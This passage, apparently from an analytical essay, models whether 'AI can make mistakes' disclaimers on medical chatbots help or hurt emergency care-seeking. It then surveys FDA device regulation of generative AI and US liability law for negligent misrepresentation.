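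The better chatbot gives wrong advice to only 1,000 people. The disclaimer leads 70 of them to stop following the advice, and 49 of those seek care. Among the 9,000 who get correct advice, 630 stop following it, and 189 of those stay at home. Overall, the disclaimer results in 140 fewer people seeking care.

| Per 10,000 emergencies | *u* = 0.5 | *u* = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drop wrong advice and seek care | 245 | 49 |
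| Drop right advice and stay at home | 105 | 189 |
| Net effect of the disclaimer | +140 | −140 |
| Still follow wrong advice | 3,150 | 630 |
| Reach care, chatbot without disclaimer | 5,600 | 8,400 |
| Reach care, chatbot with disclaimer | 5,740 | 8,260 |
| Reach care, no chatbot | 7,000 | 7,000 |

Even where the disclaimer helps, it leaves most of the harm in place. The weak chatbot keeps 1,400 people from care they would otherwise have sought, and the disclaimer leads 140 of them to seek it after all. If regular users have learned to ignore the warning and *d* is only 0.02, that number falls to 28.

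### The break-even condition

Replacing *f* with *f*(1 − *d*) in the formula and subtracting the original gives the change in the share of people who reach care:

*fd*[*u* − (1 − *s*)]

Since *f* and *d* are positive, the sign depends only on the term in brackets. A warning that makes users less likely to follow the chatbot's advice, equally for right and wrong advice, helps in emergencies only if *u* > 1 − *s*, that is, if the chatbot misses more emergencies than its users would miss alone. With *s* = 0.7, the chatbot has to miss more than 30% of emergencies.

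Withdrawing the chatbot would change the share reaching care by *f*[*u* − (1 − *s*)], and a general disclaimer has the same effect multiplied by *d*. With *d* = 0.10, the disclaimer provides a tenth of the benefit of withdrawal if the chatbot is worse than its users' own judgement, and removes a tenth of the chatbot's benefit if it is better. A general disclaimer therefore cannot bring a chatbot that fails the own-judgement standard up to that standard unless it stops everyone from following the advice.

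The net gain can stay the same even if the chatbot tends to miss the same slow, mild-looking emergencies that people miss, as it may well do. Suppose users would recognise only half of the emergencies that the weak chatbot misses but 90% of those it catches, which still averages 70%. The disclaimer then gains 175 people and loses 35, for a net gain of 140 again.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates two kinds of loss that the usual definition of appropriate reliance combines. One comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall. The other, called discrimination loss, comes from failing to tell the cases where the AI is better from those where the person is. A general disclaimer changes only how often people follow the AI.

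With the better chatbot, 9,000 of the 10,000 would reach care if everyone followed its advice and 7,000 if everyone ignored it, so a general warning can only move the total between those two figures. To get above 9,000, users would have to be better at telling when to trust the chatbot over their own judgment. If they could always tell, they would go wrong only when both were wrong, and 9,700 would reach care. No real users could do that well, so 9,700 is an upper limit.

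### Warnings that affect only wrong advice

Now let the disclaimer cut the following of wrong advice by *w* and of right advice by *r*. The change in the share reaching care becomes

*f*[*uws* − (1 − *u*)*r*(1 − *s*)]

If *r* is zero, the second term disappears and the warning helps for any value of *u*. With *w* = 0.10, it brings 245 more people to care with the weak chatbot and 49 more with the better one, and makes no one worse off.

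Few warnings will be that precise. In general, *w*/*r* has to exceed (1 − *u*)(1 − *s*)/(*us*), which is about 0.4 for the weak chatbot, 3.9 for the better one, and 42 for a chatbot that misses 1% of emergencies. As chatbots improve, right advice increasingly outnumbers wrong advice, so a warning has to be better targeted to do any good.

Bo and colleagues' rates fit into this model directly, because the rates leave out cases where people already agreed with the advice. Their tasks weren't medical, so the results are only an indication of what medical warnings might do.

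| Disclaimer effect taken from | Net change, *u* = 0.5 | Net change, *u* = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logic questions | +495 | +219 |
| Estimation | +190 | −106 |

The logic result gives a gain at either miss rate, but part of that gain comes from a small, statistically non-significant rise in following correct advice. Without that rise, the gain with the better chatbot would be 84.

The estimation row shows a problem with judging warnings by the appropriate reliance ratio. The ratio rose slightly, yet the same change in behaviour would cause 106 people to miss emergency care with the better chatbot. The ratio gives right and wrong advice equal weight, but the better chatbot gives right advice nine times as often as wrong advice. A company should measure appropriate reliance separately for right and wrong advice, then weight the two rates by how often its own product gives each.

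The same caution applies to anything else on the screen that makes advice more or less believable. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that when doctors thought a citation supported a wrong answer from the AI system CORA, they gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. The system still raised their average accuracy, which hid these errors.

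### Needless visits

The same arithmetic applies to people who don't have an emergency. Let *v* be the share of them whom the chatbot wrongly sends to hospital, and *h* the share who would go needlessly on their own. A general disclaimer changes the share who go needlessly by *fd*(*h* − *v*), so it reduces needless visits only if *v* is greater than *h*.

Suppose a million people without an emergency use the chatbot alongside the 10,000 with one. Schmieding and colleagues' participants classed about 4% of self-care cases as emergencies, so let *h* = 0.04. Let *v* = 0.12, the lowest false-alarm rate among the newer models on the Mount Sinai cases. The disclaimer then prevents 8,064 needless visits by people who stop believing a false alarm and causes 2,464 by people who stop believing correct reassurance, a net reduction of 5,600.

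With the better chatbot, the disclaimer therefore prevents 40 needless visits for each extra emergency that goes untreated. It does more good than harm only if a missed emergency is less than 40 times as bad as a needless visit. If emergencies are ten times rarer among users, the ratio rises to 400. These ratios are probably too favourable to the disclaimer, because everyday questions should set off fewer false alarms than test cases.

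OpenAI reports rates above 99% both for catching emergencies and for avoiding unnecessary escalation. Setting *u* and *v* both to 0.01 would reverse the saving, with the disclaimer leading to about 203 more untreated emergencies and 2,100 more needless visits. If those rates hold for real users, a general disclaimer that people heed makes the product worse on both counts.

The case for a disclaimer is better when the chatbot is too quick to recommend a routine appointment. In *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, LLMs with a default prompt recognised only 13.4% of cases suitable for self-care, while laypeople recognised 34.6% of the realistic self-care cases that Kopka and colleagues collected. By the same formula, a disclaimer would save about 150 unneeded appointments per 10,000 such cases. That is a real benefit, but people who ask for a warning are usually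 thinking of heart attacks. Changing the prompt also did more than this, as one alternative raised the share of self-care cases the models recognised to 29.8%, though they then missed the emergency in 2% of trials on the two emergency cases.

### Whether people follow right and wrong advice equally

The break-even of 30% holds if people follow right and wrong advice equally often before any warning. In the 2024 trial by Kopka and colleagues, 37% of people who were wrong at first switched to the right answer after correct advice from Ada, and 28% of those who were right at first gave up their answer after incorrect advice. For ChatGPT the figures were 57% and 39%. If users favour right advice to this degree, the break-even rises to a little under 40%, because a general disclaimer prevents proportionally more good decisions.

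These rates are rough because the published counts are inconsistent. They include 170 people who were wrong at first and got correct advice from Ada, but only about 141 people in that group were wrong at first. However, Denecke and Gabarron found the same tendency in stated intentions. On a seven-point scale, willingness to follow the wrong answer about chest pain averaged 3.75, compared with 5.23 and 5.58 for the two right ones.

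Whether people follow advice may depend more on its direction than on whether it's correct. In *To what extent do callers follow the advice given*, Nakubulwa, Greenfield and colleagues (2022) found that 83% of NHS 111 callers in London followed advice to look after themselves, while 42% followed advice to go to the emergency department. In an emergency, reassurance is the wrong advice, so people would follow wrong advice more readily than right advice. If we take these rates at face value as two values of *f*, the break-even would fall to about 18%.

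These figures are somewhat unreliable because a caller who was never going to seek care counts as following self-care advice. The records were also missing the advice given in two thirds of the calls. The 42% is lower than the 68.6% in Yorkshire partly because the London study looked only at the first service a caller used.

### What people do when they ignore the advice

The model also assumes that everyone who drops the advice falls back on the same judgement, but Lewis and colleagues' data suggest otherwise. Of the callers whom NHS 111 steered to self-care or primary care, 10.5% went to the emergency department within 48 hours anyway. Hospitals admitted 36.7% of them, compared with 15.8% of callers who went because NHS 111 told them to. Some of the first group will have got worse after the call, or seen a GP who sent them on, but many people who ignored reassurance evidently had good reason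 to.

People who ignore urgent advice often do much less than it recommends. In London, 34% of callers whom NHS 111 told to go to the emergency department had no further recorded contact with any urgent service. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* cites a study in which 53% of patients whom a tool triaged as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. Evaluations in *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services*, a systematic review, found that people advised to call an ambulance or go to the emergency department often planned to see a GP or manage alone. Some of the people who did less will have been right, because triage tools also overestimate urgency.

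The next table gives the model two different fallbacks, with invented values.

| Seek care after dropping wrong reassurance | Seek care after dropping a right alarm | Chatbot must miss more than |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 70% | 30% |
| 90% | 70% | 25% |
| 90% | 40% | 40% |
| 90% | 90% | 10% |

The third row combines the two patterns in the phone-line data and makes a general disclaimer harder to justify. The last row fits some of Kopka and colleagues' interviews, in which confused people decided to seek care quickly. If a warning reliably made people cautious, it could help even with a fairly good chatbot. But the interview participants were judging a written case and didn't face an ambulance bill or a night in a waiting room.

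The people who already ignore advice are also a poor guide to those who would ignore it because of a disclaimer. A disclaimer changes the behaviour of people who were already close to ignoring the advice, and their judgement may be better or worse than average.

### Anxious and reluctant users

An anxious person may read "AI can make mistakes" as a reason to doubt reassurance but not alarm. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* notes that web searches can put severe or unlikely conditions first and make health anxiety worse, and a warning beneath a reassuring answer could have a similar effect. Suppose all users respond this way and, on their own, would seek care in 95% of emergencies and go to hospital needlessly 30% of the time. With the better chatbot and the same 10% cut, applied only to reassuring advice, the disclaimer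 leads about 67 more people with emergencies to seek care, but it also causes about 18,500 needless visits per million people without an emergency.

A reluctant person may do the opposite and doubt only the chatbot's warnings to seek care. If such users would seek care in half of emergencies on their own, the same disclaimer keeps 315 more of them at home per 10,000 emergencies and prompts nobody else to seek care. There are probably many reluctant users. Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, estimate that about 14 million US adults have skipped a visit to a provider after using AI, although only 4% of those who use it for health strongly trust its accuracy.

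Nobody has published *d* separately for these two groups. Zhou and colleagues didn't measure anxiety, but they found that after reading about risks, people who enjoy analytical thinking less felt less sure about when to rely on an LLM, while people who knew more about AI felt surer. An average *d* of 0.10 could mean that the warning mostly sends worried people to hospital or that it mostly keeps reluctant people at home.

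## When a medical chatbot is a regulated device

A company may still need the FDA's authorisation to release a chatbot even if its own harm calculation favours release. That depends on whether the chatbot is legally a medical device, whether the statute excludes it, and whether the FDA has announced that it will not enforce its requirements for products of that kind. The FDA considers each function of a product separately, so a chatbot can be a device when it assesses chest pain but not when it drafts emails. The underlying technology makes no difference: Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by a consultancy that sells regulatory services, quotes the agency as saying that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices."

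### What makes software a device

Section 201(h), the part of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act that defines devices, covers any article "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions", or in curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease. Its examples are physical things such as instruments and implants, but software can also qualify, so Congress passed a law in 2016 excluding some kinds.

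Software that tells someone why their chest is tight meets this definition if its maker intends that use. The FDA infers intent from evidence and doesn't have to accept the company's own description. *Meaning of intended uses* (21 CFR 801.4, available on eCFR) defines intended use as the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for a product's labelling. Evidence of that intent can come from their statements, the product's design, or the circumstances in which they distribute it.

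There can be evidence of all these kinds for a consumer medical chatbot. An advertisement might invite people to ask about their symptoms. The design might include a button for importing lab results, or standing instructions for the chatbot to ask about warning signs. The circumstances can include the company's knowledge that people use its product for a purpose it neither labels nor advertises.

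The regulation limits this last point for devices already lawfully on the market. The FDA won't infer a new intended use just because the firm knows that health care providers use the device in other ways. This limit doesn't cover a chatbot that has no authorisation and that patients use by themselves. OpenAI publishes the number of people who ask ChatGPT health questions each week, so it could hardly claim not to know about this use.

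### Whether "not medical advice" changes the answer

A disclaimer is one piece of the evidence, and it can support a company's case when everything else agrees with it. Two examples in the FDA's guidance document *General Wellness* (6 January 2026) illustrate this. In one, a company advertises a wearable sensor to elite athletes, labels it for fitness only, and disclaims any use in diagnosis. The FDA accepts it as a wellness product, but its explanation relies on the exercise claims and doesn't mention the disclaimer. In the other, a company explicitly warns people with diabetes not to use its glucose sensor. The FDA cites that warning as a reason to treat the claim as a wellness claim, but the sensor still doesn't qualify as a wellness product because it pierces the skin.

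Both products have a use that healthy people want for reasons unrelated to illness. An answer about whether chest pain could be a heart attack has no such use, so a "not medical advice" disclaimer contradicts the answer above it. The FDA can weigh the disclaimer against the answer, the design and the advertising, and would probably find that they outweigh it.

It is less certain how far the FDA could take this against a general chatbot. Under the regulation, a firm's knowledge of medical use "may" show intent, so a company can argue that such knowledge isn't enough. It can say that it sells a general tool and users bring the medical purpose, as with a search engine. Each feature built specifically for health weakens that argument.

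The intent test also gives companies a reason not to measure or discuss their chatbots' safety, since a company that does neither leaves less proof of a medical purpose. When OpenAI's vice president of health products gave the 99% figure for recommending emergency care, she told the public something useful about safety. But she also made an oral statement about how well the product triages, which is the kind of evidence the regulation describes.

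In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) examined what models produce rather than what companies claim. They tested whether they could induce GPT-4 and Llama-3 to give the kind of decision support that the FDA regulates. Both readily did so across a range of clinical scenarios, although the FDA had authorised no LLM for that purpose. The researchers concluded that formally deploying LLMs in clinical care would require regulation.

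The study shows that a label can poorly describe what the software will do when asked. It doesn't prove that either product was a device, because a user can induce a general model to write almost anything, and the company may not have wanted the result. Both models are now old, and Sharma and colleagues found that newer models hardly ever add a medical disclaimer, so the answers probably match the fine print even less today.

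### The exclusions for wellness and decision support

The 2016 law added section 520(o) to the Act, which removes several kinds of software from the device definition. Consumer chatbot companies are most likely to claim the exclusions for wellness software and clinical decision support. The FDA revised its guidance on both in January 2026.

The wellness exclusion covers software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and has nothing to do with diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The FDA also chooses not to examine certain low-risk products that mention disease, such as an app that promotes good sleep because it may help reduce the risk of type 2 diabetes. The exclusion and this policy clearly cover a chatbot that plans meals or suggests a bedtime, but neither covers one that answers "is this rash serious?"

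Most of the new wellness text concerns wearables. Watches that estimate blood pressure, for example, can now count as wellness products if they meet certain conditions. The same passage lists features that disqualify a product, including references to specific diseases, prompts for clinical action, and treatment guidance. Read literally, the ban on naming diseases would rule out the FDA's own diabetes example, so it is probably aimed at sensors. The wording still matters for chatbots because the FDA looks for these features in the "user interface, or functionality" as well as in the advertising, so careful marketing alone won't keep a product in the wellness category.

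A wellness product may tell a user that seeing a professional could be helpful, but only if the message names no disease, describes nothing as abnormal, and contains no clinical threshold or treatment recommendation. A company could therefore jeopardize its chatbot's legal status as a wellness product by telling a user with spreading chest pain, "This could be a heart attack, so call an ambulance," even though the user needs that message.

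The decision-support exclusion has four conditions, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. The software must:

1. not analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a diagnostic test or sensor;
2. display, analyse or print medical information;
3. support or give recommendations to a health care professional;
4. let that professional review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

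Software has to meet all four criteria, and a chatbot for the public always fails the third. The FDA writes that software giving recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. One of its examples is a program that calculates insulin doses for a person with diabetes. A disclaimer telling users to check with their doctor doesn't change this, because the user is still the patient.

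The January revision relaxed the rules for clinicians' software. The FDA now says it won't enforce device requirements against a program that gives a doctor a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. Boubker, in *Digital Health Policy*, describes the two January revisions as relaxing restrictions on wearables and AI decision-making tools. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, disagrees that this was a fundamental deregulatory shift. Covington's reading is better for consumer chatbots, because the new leniency applies only to software for professionals.

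The FDA issued both revisions without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger call unusual for changes of this size (*A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, 2026).

The FDA's rules for clinicians also depend on urgency. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events can escape enforcement, but one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours cannot. The FDA reasons that a doctor facing an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to check the basis for the advice, and that automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions, increases under time pressure. A frightened patient who consults a chatbot in an emergency has no more time than the doctor and much less knowledge.

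A company that wants to move its chatbot from patients to doctors faces a further problem if the chatbot analyses photographs. The FDA treats a picture as a medical image if software analyses it for a medical purpose, even if it was taken for another reason. A chatbot that examines a phone photo of a mole would therefore fail the first condition whether the user is a patient or a doctor.

### Enforcement discretion for symptom checkers

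A product can be a device and still face no FDA review. The FDA lists software functions for which it doesn't currently intend to enforce device requirements, and two of them seem written for symptom checkers. One uses a checklist of common signs and symptoms to list possible conditions and advise on when to consult a professional. The other uses a symptom questionnaire to recommend the most appropriate type of health care facility. The FDA's *Step 7*, part of an online guide to its software policies, adds functions that help patients manage their own conditions without suggesting specific treatments.

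Whether an LLM fits these entries depends on how broadly the FDA reads "checklist" and "questionnaire". A company could argue that an AI agent that runs a full symptom interview, like those in *SymptomAI*, guides the user through a questionnaire. That is a reasonable reading, but the entries describe much more predictable software. A traditional symptom checker has a limited number of possible outputs, so a reviewer could in principle inspect them all, whereas a chatbot accepts any input and may answer the same question differently each time.

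Enforcement discretion is also weak evidence of safety. The FDA hasn't tested the products on the list and can change its policy. The median symptom checker in the 2020 audit by Schmieding and colleagues recognised only about half of emergencies, and a checker of that quality could still fall within the policy. The FDA says in its wellness guidance that inclusion doesn't establish that a product is safe or effective.

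Some companies have avoided review in other ways. MedTech Dive reported that Dexcom, a maker of glucose sensors, added a generative AI feature in 2024 that gives users personalised wellness recommendations, and said the feature needed no submission. The FDA also runs a pilot called TEMPO, which lets companies collect real-world data without prior authorisation. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone through an AI voice agent.

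### What the FDA has said about generative AI for patients

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, first met in November 2024 to discuss generative AI. It met again a year later to discuss AI devices for mental health. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Guidance from the Digital Health Advisory Committee on AI*, experts at the second meeting called for a distinction between products sold directly to consumers and prescription products with clinical oversight, and for a clearer line between medical devices and wellness products. The committee's recommendations don't bind the FDA.

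On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper open for comment until 19 October. It is not guidance and changes no policy, but it is the FDA's most detailed public account of its thinking on software that talks with patients.

The paper proposes placing each function on a grid with two axes. One measures how independently the function acts, from giving information, to directing the user, to acting alone. The other measures how severe the harm would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics reports that advice on hydrocortisone for poison ivy would rank low on this grid. Advice on adjusting insulin, or on whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain, would rank high, even though the software only supplies words.

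*FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), by the health-care law firm Hall Render, reports the FDA's view that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make an output less directive if it otherwise directs action. Avoiding words such as "recommend" or "should" may not help either, because an output becomes more directive as it becomes more specific and personal. These comments concern how risky a device is, not whether a product is a device. But a disclaimer that doesn't lower the FDA's estimate of risk will not reduce the amount of evidence it wants.

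The FDA is also considering whether software for patients is riskier than software for professionals, because patients may be less able to judge whether an output is reliable. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), another law firm's summary, highlights conversations that shift gradually from general information to instructions. The FDA also asks about harm from sending too many or too few people to hospital.

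The FDA's discussion paper doesn't answer the most important question for a general chatbot, which is whether its uses fall within the focus of the agency's oversight. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA acknowledges that companies are deploying generative AI in health care for many uses, "some or all of which" may fall outside that focus, but doesn't say which. Covington expects formal guidance to take several months or years. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and its main guidance followed years later.

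The paper is also hard to reconcile with the FDA's list of software under enforcement discretion. In the paper, the agency places advice about going to hospital with chest pain among the riskier functions, but the list includes questionnaires that recommend a type of health care facility, which could well be an emergency department. The paper doesn't change the list, so the older, more lenient position still stands.

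### Device classes and routes to market

If a chatbot is a device and no exclusion or enforcement discretion applies, its requirements depend on its class. Class I devices carry low risk, and most need no review before sale. Class II devices carry moderate risk and usually need both review and "special controls", such as specified performance tests or warnings. Class III devices carry high risk. A new type of device automatically starts in Class III unless the FDA moves it to a lower class.

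| Route | When a company uses it | What it has to show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 510(k) | A similar device is already legally on the market | The new device is substantially equivalent to the existing one |
| De Novo | No similar device exists, and the risk is low to moderate | General or special controls can reasonably assure safety and effectiveness |
| Premarket approval | The device is in Class III | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, usually from clinical trials |

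The FDA has authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, but as MedTech Dive reported in August, most don't use generative AI. Innolitics describes an exception, UpDoc, which the FDA cleared through a 510(k) in December 2025. UpDoc uses an LLM for the conversation and a fixed protocol for the medical decisions, under a clinician's supervision. An unsupervised consumer triage chatbot would have a different intended use, so its maker probably couldn't use UpDoc as the existing device that a 510(k) requires for comparison.

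De Novo is the most likely route for such a chatbot. The first company to succeed would create a category that competitors could enter through the cheaper 510(k) process, so every company has a reason to let another go first. The FDA's special controls would apply to the whole category, and if they included a warning, they would also include performance requirements.

The discussion paper suggests what evidence the FDA might want. It proposes testing the finished product, including its instructions and safeguards, not just the underlying model. The tests would cover how well the product recognises emergencies, whether it resists pressure to reassure, and whether it expresses false confidence. Refusing too often would also count as a failure. The company would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, using one of five methods that range from checking the product's answers to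 past patients' messages up to running a prospective clinical study.

Most of these methods could not measure the effect of a disclaimer. Testing on old messages, or running the chatbot without showing anyone its answers, involves no reader, and trained actors playing patients have no decision of their own to make. Only a study of real users could measure the effect, but the FDA has said it might not require a prospective study in every case.

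### Changing the model after clearance

Authorisation normally applies to a particular version of a device, and a significant change can require a new submission. This suits LLMs badly because a version may not last long. The version of ChatGPT Health that the Mount Sinai team tested, for example, was no longer available within months. The FDA generally aims to decide a De Novo request within 150 days, not counting the time the company spends answering questions, so a model could spend much of its useful life under review.

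A predetermined change control plan is meant to solve this. The company describes in advance which changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and how it will assess the effects. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission. Covington notes that the first plans appeared as early as 2020, before Congress formally gave the FDA this authority.

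A hypothetical plan for a triage chatbot might let the company replace the underlying model if the new version misses at most two of 628 different emergencies, which would meet a 1% limit. It could also cap needless referrals and require the company to retest its warning on users.

Hall Render points out that companies may find it difficult to specify generative AI changes in advance. A new model may behave differently in ways that nobody thought to test. A company that builds its chatbot on another developer's model may also not control the changes. The FDA has suggested that model developers could give it confidential information about their models, which device makers could then cite in their own applications. Device makers would still have to prove that their own products were safe.

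### Three products

The table applies the FDA's questions to three consumer products. The entries are judgements based on the current texts, and the FDA could reach different ones.

| Question | General chatbot | Health mode that reads medical records | Triage app |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does it have a medical purpose? | Disputed | Probably | Yes |
| Does the wellness exclusion apply? | Only to lifestyle advice | Only to lifestyle advice | No |
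| Does the decision-support exclusion apply? | No, because the users are patients | No, because the users are patients | No, because the users are patients |
| Does enforcement discretion apply? | Unclear | Unclear, and unlikely for treatment advice | Probably, if it uses a set questionnaire |

The argument that a chatbot isn't a device is strongest for general chatbots. The FDA has long treated electronic textbooks and general-purpose tools as outside the definition, and a chatbot that answers questions on any subject resembles both. The resemblance is weaker when the chatbot uses someone's age, symptoms and medicines to tell them what to do that night, which a textbook doesn't do. If the FDA wanted to act, it would probably cite the company's published usage figures and any instructions written specially for medical conversations.

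A health mode that reads medical records is harder to defend as general-purpose, since its maker built it for health. Displaying a record could fall under separate exclusions in section 520(o) for software that stores or shows medical data, but explaining that a potassium result is dangerous, or that two medicines shouldn't be taken together, goes further than display. The FDA would weigh OpenAI's fine print against the product's design and what the company has said about the product's ability to spot emergencies.

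The triage app is clearly a device, because its maker says it advises people how urgently to seek care. But if it asks set questions and recommends a type of facility, the FDA's list probably protects it from enforcement. A company that openly claims a medical purpose can therefore be more legally secure than one that disclaims it. Replacing the set questions with an LLM could remove that protection, even if the LLM were more accurate.

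A company that can't tell whether its chatbot is a regulated device can ask the FDA for its view in writing through a 513(g) request. The risk is that the FDA may say the product needs authorisation. The FDA's answer doesn't settle the company's exposure to lawsuits and state laws.

### The contrast with the European Union

The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation also relies on the manufacturer's purpose, but it defines that purpose by what the manufacturer states in the labelling, instructions, promotional material and clinical evaluation. A consistent disclaimer therefore has more weight than under the American test, which also covers the circumstances of distribution. But being a device has more severe consequences in the EU. Software that supplies information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is at least in Class IIa, so an independent body must assess it before sale. The class rises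 to IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration in someone's health, and to III if it could cause death. The FDA publishes a list of symptom checkers it chooses not to regulate, and the EU has no equivalent, so a triage chatbot that escapes review in the United States could face the strictest class in Europe. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed easing the classification rule for software.

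### Lighter or stricter rules

The FDA received hundreds of comments on its paper from patients, health-care providers and companies, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the two-axis grid in its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). It warns that rules that are too strict or too lax could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber also wants the FDA to clarify that "device" doesn't include software outside the legal definition, which would protect many chatbots from device regulation.

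The strongest argument for lighter review before launch is timing. Innolitics argues that a premarket study tests one version of a model on one population, months before anyone uses it, and can bankrupt a small company. It would accept less evidence before release in exchange for continuous checks afterward. Innolitics sells regulatory and engineering services, so it would benefit from more companies entering the market, but the short life of LLM versions supports its argument. Some harm would still occur before the checks detected it, and a person who stays home with a heart attack may never appear in the chatbot company's data.

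Strict rules could also make the advice worse. The FDA considers specific, personal instructions riskier than general information, so a company could lower its regulatory burden by making its chatbot vaguer. Vaguer answers would not help the dizzy person who had to search a long ChatGPT answer for an instruction. The FDA's plan to count excessive refusals and needless escalation as failures would help, but only for products it reviews.

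FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* suggests that the FDA may need new powers to carry out some of its ideas for oversight after launch. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties.

Supporters of stricter rules can point out that Congress exempted decision support for professionals who can check the reasoning behind a recommendation. Patients usually can't, so there is less reason to exempt software that advises them. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for safety and performance, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate their tools. The groups' members would benefit from this shift in responsibility,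 but the argument is even stronger for consumer chatbots, where no clinician is involved.

A regulator might, for example, require the instruction that helped GPT-5-mini catch more emergencies in Yamin and colleagues' tests. A fix that simple should have been part of the product's testing. Under enforcement discretion, or in the present regulatory uncertainty, nobody outside the company can require it before launch.

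Much of the disagreement comes from treating all health answers alike. Explaining a word on a lab report seldom does harm within hours, and reviewing every such answer would be expensive and bring little benefit. Wrong advice on whether to call an ambulance, or how much insulin to take, can do serious harm the same night. Clinicians often agree on the right answer to these questions, so the advice is practical to test. Review before launch is easiest to justify for these functions, which the FDA's grid already ranks as high-risk. As a modest first step, the FDA could decide whether its two symptom-checker entries cover LLMs. It would not have to wait for Congress, because enforcement discretion is its own policy.

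## Who is liable when a user relies on the advice

The United States has no special law for people who are hurt by following a chatbot's bad medical advice. They have to sue using older kinds of claim, and the effect of a disclaimer depends on which one they use. A disclaimer matters most when the claim is that the company gave false information, because the injured person must show that it was reasonable to rely on that information. It matters much less when the claim is that the company could have built a safer product.

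### False information that causes injury

American courts take many of their rules on careless false statements from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of judge-made law published by the American Law Institute. State courts often adopt its wording, although it isn't a statute.

Section 552 makes a business liable for financial loss if it carelessly supplies false information to guide other people's business transactions and they lose money through "justifiable reliance" on it. The Supreme Court of North Carolina quotes the section in explaining when people can sue over an accountant's negligence. *Negligent Misrepresentation*, part of a practice guide for Arizona lawyers, gives the same rule for that state. Section 552 fits medical chatbots poorly because a person asking about chest pain isn't making a business transaction.

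Under section 311, someone who carelessly gives false information is liable for physical injuries to a person who acts on it in "reasonable reliance". The law firm Severson & Werson describes a plaintiff who sued over a false certificate that poultry came from humanely raised chickens, but couldn't use section 311 because there was no physical injury.

The clearest account of section 311 in California, where users have filed several of the recent suits against OpenAI, is the Supreme Court of California's *Garcia v. Superior Court* (1990). A parole officer told Grace Morales that a violent parolee who had threatened to kill her was not going to come looking for her. The parolee kidnapped and killed her, and her children sued. The court held that they had to allege four things:

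1. The officer had a duty to take care over what he told her.
2. He carelessly gave her false information.
3. She actually relied on it, and it was reasonable to do so.
4. Her reliance led to her death.

The complaint failed on the third point. It described a woman who feared the parolee because of his threats, and it did not allege that she believed the officer. The court allowed the children to amend it.

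The court found that the officer had no obligation to say anything about the parolee, but had to take care once he chose to speak. The duty covers anyone who gives out information to further their own interests and should realise that someone's safety may depend on it. When people could get physically hurt, the speaker may be liable even if the information was free. A company that lets a free chatbot answer questions about chest pain is in a similar position.

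A disclaimer can affect duty, carelessness and reliance. Duty depends partly on how likely people are to take the speaker seriously, so a company could argue that its warning made reliance unlikely. OpenAI would find this hard to argue because it publishes how many people ask ChatGPT health questions each week. A company can be careless in how it communicates information as well as in how it checks it, so a clear warning is some evidence of care. The disclaimer helps the company most on reliance, because the company can argue that the user had no good reason to believe the answer.

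The judges in *Garcia v. Superior Court* disagreed about whether the children could also bring an ordinary negligence claim, which would not require reasonable reliance. If the user was partly to blame, the type of claim affects the damages. In California, a careless victim loses a share of the damages for ordinary negligence, but according to a separate opinion in *Garcia*, this defence isn't available against negligent misrepresentation. If a man lost $1 million because a chatbot wrongly reassured him, and a jury found him 30% to blame for ignoring the footer, he would get $700,000 for ordinary negligence. For misrepresentation, he would get the full $1 million if the jury found his reliance reasonable and nothing if it didn't.

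Someone who never read the advice may still have a claim if they were injured because another person relied on it. In *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District*, the California Supreme Court used section 311 and a related section on intentional misstatements to allow a student's claim against school officials who had written glowing references for a man later accused of molesting her. The school that hired him had relied on the references, which she had not seen. Similarly, a parent might act on a chatbot's advice about a feverish child, who never saw the warning or agreed to any terms.

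### What makes reliance reasonable

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's false statement is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Air Canada's chatbot told him that passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. The reply linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt bought two flights and applied for the reduced fare, but the airline refused a refund.

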